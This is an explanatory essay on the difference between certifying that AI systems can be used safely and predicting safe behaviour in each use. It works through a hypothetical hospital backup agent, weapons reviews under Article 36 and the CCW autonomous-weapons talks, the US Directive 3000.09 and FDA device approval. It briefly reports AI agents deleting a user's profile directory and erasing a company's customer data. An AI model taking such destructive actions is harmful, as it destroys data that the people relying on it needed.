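# Certifying that an AI system can be used safely and predicting that it will act safely each time

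## What is the difference between certifying that a system can be used safely and predicting that it will act safely each time?

Safety certification means examining a kind of product before people rely on it and recording, usually in a document with legal weight, that its risks are acceptable for a stated use. Aviation authorities do this for aircraft and health regulators do it for medical devices. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions calls for states to do a comparable check on new weapons. Examiners assess the product once, or once per version, and never see the thousands or millions of uses that follow. Companies and governments now want similar findings about AI systems, including software agents, which are programs built on AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as file systems and web browsers.

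People easily mistake a finding that a system can be used safely for a forecast. Someone who reads that a system is "safe" may conclude that it will not harm their own records tonight. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who write technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context. The guide recommends avoiding the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because readers tend to take it as a promise of no risk at all. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

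### Three claims about one backup agent

Suppose a company sells a software agent that manages a hospital's backups. Each night it copies patient records to a second site, checks the copies, and deletes old ones to free storage. It also restores files when staff ask for them. The danger is that it will delete the only good copy of records that a ward still needs. An authority has certified the agent only for use with human confirmation switched on, which means a technician must review and approve each deletion before the agent carries it out.

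Real agents have come close to this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an AI model that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

The **design-level claim** is that there are conditions of use which real operators can meet and under which the risk is acceptable. Write C for a set of conditions and r for the highest risk the authority will tolerate:

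There is a C, achievable in practice, such that Risk(C) ≤ r.

For the backup agent, this means that a hospital can run it with confirmation on and that doing so poses an acceptable risk to the hospital's records.

The **failure-rate claim** is that, across uses within those conditions, harm occurs no more often than p:

P(harm | C) ≤ p.

For the agent, the claim might be that with confirmation on, no more than one deletion job in 100,000 destroys a record somebody needed. Only a very large number of test runs could support that figure. Engineers of critical systems routinely make such claims. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, sustained for 20 hours. The paper also separates how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, so a full statement includes both the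 failure rate and a level of confidence in it, such as 95%.

The **instance-level claim** is that on this occasion, given everything known about it, harm will not occur or is sufficiently improbable. With K for that knowledge and ε for the highest acceptable probability:

P(harm | this use, K) ≤ ε.

For the agent, the claim concerns tonight's job, on this hospital's storage, with this technician on duty. The claim depends heavily on K, because a technician who knows that a ward renamed its storage volume this afternoon may have good reason to expect trouble, while a colleague who doesn't know this has none.

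### What follows from what

Instance-level claims add up to a failure-rate claim, provided that they hold for every use within C. Sort the jobs into kinds, and let kind i make up a share wᵢ of all jobs and cause harm with probability hᵢ. Then

P(harm | C) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

and if no hᵢ exceeds p, neither does the total, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

A failure-rate claim in turn supports the design-level claim, given two further premises. The first is that p is low enough for the severity of the harm and the number of uses. At one loss per 100,000 jobs, a hospital that runs 50 deletion jobs a day would lose needed records about once every five and a half years, but across 400 such hospitals a loss would occur about every five days. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a technology repeats them on a vast scale. The second premise is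 that operators can meet C. If a certificate required the technician to open and read 200,000 files before each approval, it might describe a very safe way to run the agent, but no hospital could follow it in practice.

A system that can be used safely won't necessarily act safely each time, because people may not use it under the safe conditions. Suppose hospitals use an agent that is certified as safe for deletion jobs when confirmation is on. If 60% of jobs run with confirmation on and cause harm once in 100,000 times, while the other 40% run with it off and cause harm once in 500, the overall rate is about one in 1,240, roughly eighty times the rate under the certified conditions. The certificate remains true because hospitals can use the agent safely, even though they often don't.

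Nor does a low rate protect a particular job. Suppose the agent always misreads a volume that staff have renamed the same day. It lists the volume as a duplicate, the technician sees a plausible list and approves it, and the records go. If one job in 100,000 is of this kind and all the others go well, the failure-rate claim holds, just. In the sum above, one kind of job has w = 0.00001 and h = 1. For tonight's job on a renamed volume, harm is certain, and a person who knew both the flaw and the renaming could see it coming. (Which group of past jobs should supply the probability for tonight's is the reference class problem, and it has no mechanical solution.)

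The same arithmetic makes a rate measured in testing hard to apply to a hospital. A hospital that renames its volumes every week has different weights wᵢ from the tester's, and so a different rate with the same agent. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests of AI behaviour for often reducing it to one summary score that shifts with the mix of situations in the test. Mathematical guarantees can avoid this dependence. *Controllable AI* (2026) contrasts a benchmark, which measures typical behaviour on a fixed test set, with a certificate, which holds for any mix of prompts and lists the conditions under which it can fail. So far, such guarantees mostly cover single features or layers of a model, which are far smaller than a whole backup agent.

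One safe night is little evidence that an agent can be used safely. An uncertified agent with confirmation turned off is still safe on a night when the storage is half empty and the job deletes nothing.

### "Can" and "tends to"

Philosophers have terms for the difference between what something can do and what it does. A disposition is a property such as fragility. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "ability" to mean a power that relates an agent to an action. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve. When she is at the service line with a ball and racquet, she also has the specific ability, because nothing prevents her from serving.

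A hospital whose staff know how to run the agent with confirmation on has the general ability to use it safely. It may lack the specific ability at three in the morning, when the only technician is in another building. Even when staff have the specific ability, it doesn't follow that they will use the agent safely, just as a player at the line may hit the net or decide not to serve. Strictly, "can be used safely" ascribes to the agent what psychologists call an affordance, a way in which a thing lends itself to being acted on. A trail can be walkable, for example, even though walkers often leave it.

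Adding facts can also rule out safe use that was possible given fewer facts. In *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, Garrett (2026) describes and disputes an account on which a person can do something, relative to certain facts, when those facts are compatible with their doing it. Garrett offers counterexamples to this as a theory of ability, but the idea that what is possible depends on which facts are considered is useful for interpreting certificates. Safe use is possible relative to the agent's design and the hospital's staffing plan, but not once those facts include tonight's empty control room.

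Some philosophers hold that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view shares several problems with the older analysis on which having an ability means that one would succeed if one tried. Even if the view is right, a disposition to succeed when trying differs from a disposition to try.

AI researchers make much the same distinction between capability and propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as focusing on what systems can and cannot do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Developers also use this distinction. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026)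 treats capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may exhibit in completing them.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be fully capable of finding the best allocation and still produce poor ones because it has a propensity to favour one gender or age group. In their mathematical model, more capability only raises the chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity has an ideal range, and both too little and too much of it cause harm. The backup agent, for example, destroys records if it deletes too readily, but if it is too reluctant to delete anything, the storage fills up and new backups fail.

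A test can show that the agent is able to recognise a renamed volume when a tester asks it to look carefully, but it doesn't show whether the agent looks on an ordinary night. We can reliably infer what an agent will do from what it is able to do only when it lacks an ability. For example, an agent that has no means of deleting files will not delete any.

### Conditions of use and who relies on them

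The design-level claim depends on C, the conditions of use, which are the tasks, users, settings, safeguards and limits under which a certificate holds. Intended use is narrower. It is the purpose for which the maker or buyer presents the system for review, which here is managing a hospital's backups. The European Union's AI Act combines the two. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a system's "intended purpose" includes the specific context and conditions of use, as given in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If a company's manual required confirmation but its brochure showed the agent running unattended all night, the system's intended purpose would be unclear.

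The operator is the person or organisation that decides to use the system on a given occasion, in this case the hospital. (The AI Act calls this party the "deployer" and uses "operator" more widely, for importers and distributors too.)

The conditions have to describe the system's surroundings because that is where the hazards are. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The conditions also have to specify a version of the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that many applications run on models that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control. If the model inside the hospital's backup agent changes in March, a finding from January is about a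 system the hospital no longer uses.

A regulator decides once about a product. It can judge whether workable conditions for safe use exist, but however diligent it is, it cannot predict that the product will act safely every night, because it cannot know which ward will rename which volume two years later. The hospital decides about each use, even if only by leaving the agent switched on, and it has access to the local facts. Failure rates matter most to those who are responsible for many uses at once, such as an insurer or a group of hospitals.

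### Two complaints

Critics of certification object that the claim that a system can be used safely is too weak to protect anyone, because almost anything is safe under *some* conditions. Patients whose records have been deleted are not helped by the fact that the hospital could have kept confirmation on. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the related point that a developer can fully comply with an AI safety framework while its system remains unsafe. ISO/IEC also rank measures that depend on people below safe design, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. By that ranking, an agent that cannot delete records would be preferable to one that must ask first.

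In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) recounts how an AI agent erased three months of PocketOS's customer data in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the tools, while much of the online audience blamed him. Agreed conditions of use would have helped to settle who was at fault, but they would not have restored the data.

How far this complaint succeeds depends on what "conditions which real operators can meet" means. The critics are right if it means only that a well-run hospital could comply on a good day. But it could also mean that ordinary hospitals must be likely to comply, even on short-staffed nights, and then the certificate needs evidence about people as well as software. ISO/IEC favour something like this stronger reading, since they want designers to plan for predictable human behaviour even when it departs from the instructions.

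The opposite complaint is that no tool or professional can offer the guarantee an instance-level claim requires. Surgeons do not guarantee that every operation will succeed, nor do ladder makers guarantee that every climb will be safe. ISO/IEC (1990) wrote in the first edition of their guide that "there can be no absolute safety". Two recent papers make the argument mathematically. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that any certification method that never approves an unsafe agent must fail to approve some safe agent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of systems, no computable procedure can always finish and give a correct yes-or-no verdict about a system's unbounded future.

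These theorems rule out less than they may seem to. A regulator can accept a method that rejects some safe products, as cautious regulators already do. *The Ineliminable Anchor* exempts procedures that may abstain, and it grants that simulation can check any fixed, finite period if the environment is fixed. Tonight's backup job is finite, and the result does not apply to a check that can answer "don't know" and hold the job until morning. The harder obstacle is probably that a hospital is not a fixed environment. Whether a ward still needs a particular record may depend on something a doctor has not yet told anyone.

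## What does a weapons review certify, and who answers for each attack?

A battlefield changes even more than a hospital does, yet most states have accepted a duty to assess weapons before their forces use them in battle. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break international law.

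A weapons review produces an unusual design-level certificate, because it concerns lawfulness, while most certificates concern risk. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law or IHL, forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that commanders expect to do excessive harm to them, but it doesn't forbid every attack in which civilians die. A favourable review therefore means that forces can use the weapon without breaking the law. The weapon may still be dangerous to bystanders, and forces may still use it unlawfully.

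### From first study to adoption

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains how the duty to review a weapon applies at each stage of its life. The duty begins when a state starts studying a weapon, including by paying a company or university to research it, though a review at that stage can be light. Reviews usually become more thorough once development starts. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review, whatever the seller or another government has concluded, partly because it may pair the weapon with equipment the seller never considered. The last review comes before the weapon enters service and can be short if the earlier ones went well.

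The duty to review covers weapons, means and methods of warfare. A weapon includes its integral components, so when a state buys a targeting sensor as a critical part of a missile system, the reviewers must consider the sensor too. "Means" are equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli AI systems that suggest people and buildings as targets, even though officers make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain does not count as a means of warfare. "Methods" are ways of using weapons, such as sending drones in swarms.

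A weapon counts as new again, and needs a fresh review, when it changes materially. In one of Buchan's examples, a state modifies the software that guards its own networks so that the software can pursue attackers into their networks. The modified software needs a fresh review, but a drone made lighter to save fuel doesn't.

Reviewers check whether any rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon, and if none does, they test it against the general rules. They have to consider all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law. Article 36 doesn't require them to judge whether the weapon is efficient, affordable or morally acceptable. They need to understand its test results, because the legal answer depends on technical facts such as whether the weapon can tell a soldier from a farmer.

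Many weapons probably never get a review. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but according to a 2019 article cited by Buchan, fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but review weapons anyway, the United States expressly as a matter of policy. Governments usually keep the reviews secret, and the state that wants the weapon also judges it. Outsiders can seldom find out what conditions a review attached, or even whether it took place.

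### "In some or all circumstances"

The treaty's phrase allows for three outcomes. Let U be the set of circumstances in which the state normally expects to use the weapon. If the weapon would break the law throughout U, the state may not field it. If nothing about the weapon would break the law anywhere in U, the reviewers can approve it outright. If it would break the law in only part of U, they can approve it for a smaller set C that leaves this part out:

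C ⊆ U, and for every circumstance in C the weapon can be used lawfully.

Incendiary weapons show how a reviewer can approve a weapon for some uses and not others. No general ban on them exists, but international humanitarian law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Buchan reads this rule as barring their use against people but not against equipment, so a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for structures and vehicles where nobody is present. Sometimes a written instruction is enough to impose such a limit. In other cases engineers can build it into the weapon, and Buchan quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". A built-in limit is more dependable because it works even if nobody reads the instructions.

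U contains only normal or expected use. Buchan takes this rule from two publications of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its 1987 commentary on the protocol and its 2006 guide to weapons reviews. Without the rule, no weapon could pass outright, since a soldier can use any rifle to shoot a prisoner. But reviewers have less to consider than product designers, who ISO/IEC say should also plan for predictable misuse. The contents of U then depend largely on what the state honestly expects, so an army that plans to fight through the winter can't dismiss use in snow as misuse.

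The rule also separates a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature from one that somebody uses indiscriminately. The usual textbook example of the first is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which its crews could aim at a city but not at a particular building. As an example of the second, Buchan describes a soldier who fires her rifle blindly into dense woodland because she hears a rustle. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, but the same shots are probably lawful if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that woodland. A review of the rifle could not have distinguished these cases, because they differ only in what the soldier knows.

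Three principles of IHL work in this way:

- **Distinction** requires forces to direct attacks at specific military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack** require a commander to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even when the expected harm isn't excessive.

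These judgements all depend on facts that exist only at the time, such as who is in the building or whether the attack could wait until they leave. Commanders normally make the judgements because they have the best view of those facts. In the terms used for the backup agent, the reviewer settles C and the commander has K, the knowledge about this occasion.

The reviewer's work still affects the commander's. Buchan argues that if a weapon makes it harder to comply with the three principles, reviewers should attach conditions, which the military then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan's most pointed example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks targets to their homes. Even when used as intended, it creates a problem because it brings attacks into places where families live. Buchan would have the review warn commanders about excessive civilian harm,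 require a careful estimate of that harm before each strike, and stress alternatives such as waiting or using a less destructive munition.

### What changes when the weapon selects the target

With a rifle, one person sees a figure, decides whether it is a legitimate target and fires. An autonomous weapon spreads that decision over time. Months or years before an attack, engineers decide which patterns in the sensor data will count as a target. A commander later decides where to send the weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. The weapon then applies the engineers' criteria to whatever its sensors detect, possibly hours after the commander's decision.

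Part of the judgement about each attack is therefore already built into the design when the reviewers see it. They can and need to test this part, because the commander cannot change it in the field. Proportionality is harder to build into the design, because the military value of a particular truck depends on the state of the battle, which no engineer can know in advance.

Buchan illustrates the reviewers' position with an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes well between combatants and civilians when it travels slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does far worse at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewers respond with a checklist, so that commanders use the vehicle only in conditions where it can comply with the principle of distinction.

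This answer is sensible, but the checklist is harder to write than it sounds. If speed, terrain and weather each have two values, there are eight combinations, and the tests in the example cover two of them. A commander who wants to send the vehicle slowly over mud in light rain has no test result to rely on. The reviewers can either approve only the one combination that went well, which may leave the army with a vehicle it can rarely use, or ask for more tests.

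Some conditions are also easier to meet than others. Engineers can lock the gun above a certain speed and the commander can choose the route, but nobody can control the weather, which may change after the vehicle has left. It will probably stay the same during a twenty-minute patrol but may well change during a twelve-hour one, so the checklist should probably limit the length of the mission too. It would be better still if the vehicle stopped firing when its sensors showed poor visibility, though the reviewers would then have to test that function as well.

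Even perfect compliance with a checklist of this kind doesn't account for the mix of civilians and combatants the vehicle will meet. Suppose that in good conditions it mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a combatant and correctly recognises 95% of combatants. On a largely abandoned front line, where it meets ten combatants for every civilian, it fires on an average of one civilian for every 9,500 combatants. In a market town, where it meets 500 civilians for every combatant, it fires on an average of 0.5 civilians and 0.95 combatants for each combatant it meets, so just over a third of the people it fires on are civilians.

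The speed, the ground, the weather and the vehicle's accuracy are the same in both places. Even if a test report described the vehicle as 99.9% accurate with civilians, an attack in the town could still be plainly unlawful. So the checklist needs an entry about the population, which only someone with current information can fill in. The figures also omit surrendering combatants, whom the law protects but the vehicle may not recognise.

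Buchan lists further reasons why good test results for an AI system might mislead a reviewer:

- Developers often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good record of telling civilians from combatants may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement".
- The training data may leave out situations that the system will meet.
- A system that goes on learning may change after the review.
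- An enemy may deliberately deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that the system takes it for a military transport.

Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may restrict it to defensive purposes, stable environments or use under direct human control. (How well people can supervise such a system is an empirical question.) If these limits don't work, the state may have to give the weapon up.

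### How much of the law of targeting can a review take in?

Buchan argues that a review should inform commanders as well as control which weapons reach them. Buchan calls this a "dyadic process", in which the commander combines the reviewers' findings about the machine with knowledge of the place. The process suits the armed vehicle well, but it depends on reviewers who have found the conditions that matter and a commander who reads them and has time to apply them. If a flaw appears only when smoke drifts across the sensor, and nobody tested for smoke, the commander will get an incomplete list of conditions with no sign that anything is missing.

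Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, in a 2023 article that Buchan cites, include the law of targeting in the weapons review. Their example is a weapon that affects a wide area, such as a mortar. A review may recommend against using it on military objectives within or close to a civilian population unless the military advantage outweighs the risk of collateral damage. For a mortar, this condition decides little in advance, because the commander still has to judge proportionality. An autonomous weapon, though, already contains criteria for choosing targets when the reviewers examine it. If they leave the law of targeting entirely to commanders, nobody with legal training may ever assess those criteria, so the case for a wider review is strongest there.

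Buchan reports that Australia's defence department, like Copeland and colleagues, favours reviews throughout a weapon's life, but Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change. A change in an AI system may be material without appearing so. Suppose engineers retrain the armed vehicle's software on new images. The vehicle's function, targets and weight stay the same, and it may become more accurate on average, but it may also start to confuse farm tools with rifles. Reviewers who judge materiality only by the weapon's function would miss this. Repeating the full legal review after each update may be impractical, but repeating the tests that supported its conclusion seems like the minimum.

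The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, asks what a review does to ensure that a weapon is used as intended. The treaty doesn't provide for an inspector to monitor the weapon once it is in service. Defenders of reviews can reply that rules of engagement bind soldiers, that superiors can punish those who ignore them, and that a written condition makes it harder for a commander to claim ignorance afterwards. These are real incentives, but they depend on the same armed force that wanted the weapon, and secrecy keeps outsiders from checking them. Like the backup agent's certificate, a review can remain correct even when forces ignore its conditions.

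### Two prohibitions in the Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A group of government experts worked on a draft that it revised as talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains two prohibitions that correspond closely to the difference between certifying a weapon and judging a use of it. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

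Paragraph III.1 prohibits the use, in all circumstances, of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, or that are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". Forces cannot lawfully use a system with such a design under any conditions, and paragraph III.4 adds that states shall refrain from making or acquiring it.

Paragraph III.2 prohibits the use of a system if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of that use. Whether a weapon complies can therefore change from one use to the next. III.1 doesn't cover the armed vehicle, because forces can use it lawfully in good conditions. But if a commander sends it at speed into a storm, where it distinguishes poorly between lawful and unlawful targets, III.2 may well forbid the use.

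Suppose a commander sends the vehicle to a mountain village in deep snow, and no one has tested it in snow. If nobody can anticipate its effects there, III.2 forbids the attack, even if the vehicle turns out to perform perfectly. Under III.1, not knowing how it handles snow doesn't matter so long as it has lawful uses elsewhere.

III.2 still requires less than instance-level assurance. A commander may reasonably anticipate that a weapon will destroy the radars in an empty valley and harm nothing else, without knowing which radar it will hit first. The paragraph also sets no numerical limit on civilian harm. Somebody could anticipate harm to one civilian for every 9,500 combatants, or to one for every two, and whether either effect is sufficiently limited depends on the rest of IHL.

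No review can settle III.2 in advance, because the circumstances of use are still in the future. But reviewers can record where their tests give commanders a basis for anticipating effects. The rolling text also recommends measures that make effects easier to anticipate. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should ensure that a system can't significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention. They should also review a system again when a modification significantly affects how it selects targets or its expected effects.

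In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) singled out the same prohibition, which had become paragraph 32 of the experts' draft report in July. It read that paragraph together with another on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. These requirements support each other, because a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a system whose behaviour testers can't predict or explain.

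A state that considers existing law sufficient can argue that none of this is new law, because III.2 follows from rules that states have already accepted. Article 51 of the 1977 protocol already classes an attack as indiscriminate when it uses a means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires. Proportionality also compares *expected* harm with *anticipated* advantage, and a commander with no basis for an expectation can't make the comparison. Turkey took a cautious position of this sort in September 2026. According to a transcript published by the UN, its delegation was ready to join consensus on the understanding that the experts' text neither created nor altered obligations.

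The argument seems broadly right about the content of III.2, but it is a weak reason for not writing the rule down. If the rule already binds everyone, a treaty stating it would add little burden for law-abiding states and would save them from deriving it again in every dispute. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement delivered in March, called for the text to become a binding instrument. The wording matters in the section it addressed, which provides that states "should" conduct legal reviews even though Article 36 already obliges the protocol's parties to do so.

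### What states agreed in 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out a change in the definition that affects what reviewers would have to examine. Earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted definition refers to weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

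The group's chair said the meaning was the same. *EJIL: Talk!* doubts this. A launcher is designed to work with its missile, but in a network of sensors and weapons, the sensor that finds a target may change from day to day. Any equipment that could contribute to an attack might then need a review under Article 36. This would be a serious problem for certification, because reviewers would have to approve a combination that doesn't exist until the attack begins. They could still review each component and set rules for how components may connect, but good results for the components would not show how a particular combination behaves.

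Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, said the September report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report "heavily watered-down".

The decision about negotiations fell to the CCW's Review Conference in November. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold describes how the text became weaker overnight, with a "protocol" becoming an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions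 and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by half past three both had been removed.

On 21 November states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. No treaty yet contains the wording of III.1 or III.2. Article 36 and the general rules of IHL still apply, and states still interpret them separately.

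### "Sufficient confidence" in the American directive

The United States has its own rules for approving autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that a system:

- functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt to it;
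- completes its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends, and otherwise ends the engagement or asks an operator for further input;
- is robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

Much of this is a claim about failure rates, but the directive's policy section specifies neither a rate nor a level of confidence in it. "Minimize" doesn't set a limit either, since the lowest failure rate that engineers can achieve may still be too high. The department evidently sees the need for figures, because it has one of its under secretaries oversee the development of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Some vagueness is defensible, because a single threshold would make little sense in a policy that covers everything from a ship's missile defences to an armed ground vehicle. But it means that two officials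 could apply the directive correctly to the same test report and still disagree about whether the confidence is sufficient.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Two of the three posts are the same both times. Some systems are exempt, such as weapons that defend a base or ship by intercepting incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. These weapons target objects rather than people and operate in a fairly predictable setting, so tests are probably a better guide to how they will perform in use than they would be for a vehicle that roams.

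The directive's strongest provisions cover changes to a weapon or its use. A modified weapon needs new approval if it differs so much from the approved version that it falls outside what the officials reviewed. Relevant differences include changes to the algorithms, the intended missions, environments and targets, and the countermeasures the department expects from an enemy. Moving the armed vehicle from open country to towns could therefore require a new review even if its code stays the same. The department must also monitor fielded systems for changes in design or surroundings that call for more tests. These rules fit the market town calculation, where the change of place alone made the outcome worse. They also go further than the rolling text, whose clause on repeat reviews covers only developments and modifications of the system itself.

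In June 2026 the department ordered a revision of the 2023 wording, which stands until a new text replaces it. The definitions affect which weapons need the senior approvals, because a weapon that counts as only semi-autonomous doesn't need them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap and favours updating the existing definitions.

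### Who answers when the checklist was followed?

Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war. Neither Article 36 nor the directive transfers responsibility for an attack to the reviewers. The rolling text states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

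These principles give clear answers in some cases. If the commander of the armed vehicle ignores the checklist, sends it into a crowded town in a storm and civilians die, both the commander and the state have to answer for the decision. If a state that is party to the protocol fielded the vehicle without any review, it broke its duty under Article 36. A commander who had no warning about bad weather would then have a much better defence.

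Responsibility is difficult to assign when everybody followed the rules. The reviewers tested carefully and attached sensible conditions. The commander kept to those conditions, had good reason to believe that the area had no civilians in it, and set a short time limit. The vehicle then shot a shepherd after misidentifying his staff as a rifle. The commander made a lawful decision on the information available, and criminal courts generally don't convict people of war crimes for honest and reasonable mistakes. The engineers didn't choose this attack, and the reviewers never claimed that the vehicle would make no errors.

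A human soldier may also mistake a staff for a rifle without committing a crime. Investigators can ask what the soldier saw and whether the belief was reasonable, but for the vehicle they have to ask whether it was reasonable to field and launch a machine with this error rate. The evidence they need is divided among a test report, a secret review and an earlier order. The state is answerable for the conduct of its armed forces in both cases, but there may be no individual who is answerable unless someone decided beforehand how many such errors were acceptable and signed off on that number.

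## What does approval of a medical device certify about each patient?

Regulators of medical devices sometimes decide in advance how many errors they will accept. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Before the trial, its designers discussed with the FDA what share of diseased and healthy patients the system should classify correctly. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system met those targets and still missed about one in eight of the people it was meant to find. The FDA knew this and could still authorise the system, because the legal standard is about groups of patients.

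### The legal standard

Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 860.7, the FDA decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. According to FDA (2012), a device counts as safe when the probable health benefits of its intended uses and conditions of use "outweigh any probable risks", provided that it comes with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that it poses no "unreasonable risk of illness or injury". A device counts as effective when it will give clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population".

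Each of these phrases describes a population. Probable benefit and probable risk are averages over everyone who will use the device, so they depend on how common each kind of case is, as the backup agent's failure rate does. Benefits can therefore outweigh risks overall even if some kinds of patient end up worse off. If 90% of patients gain 10 units of health and 10% lose 30, the average patient gains 6. The FDA may still reject such a device under the ban on unreasonable risk, or exclude the harmed group, but only if somebody has identified that group.

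The phrase "a significant portion" allows for patients whom the device doesn't help, and the regulation attaches no percentage to it. The intended uses and conditions of use, which reviewers take from advertising as well as labels, define the population. "Reasonable assurance" describes how confident the agency must be in its finding about that population, not the probability that the next patient will be fine.

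The FDA's rules on evidence fit this reading. The agency doesn't accept isolated case reports as proof that a device is safe or effective, but it may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable. A single case can expose a flaw that affects many people, even though it is weak evidence that the device is safe or effective across a population.

### Three routes to the market

US law sorts devices into three classes, with the riskiest in class III. How much evidence a maker needs depends on which of three main routes the device takes.

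| Route | Usual candidates | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, known as the predicate |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from evidence about the device itself |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | The same assurance, usually from well-controlled clinical studies |

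(Strictly, only the last route ends in "approval", though people commonly use the word for all three.)

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which doesn't require makers to test a device prospectively on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. When a device differs technologically from its predicate, the law allows the FDA to request only the information it needs to decide whether the two are equivalent. If they aren't, the new device goes into class III by default, as the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains.

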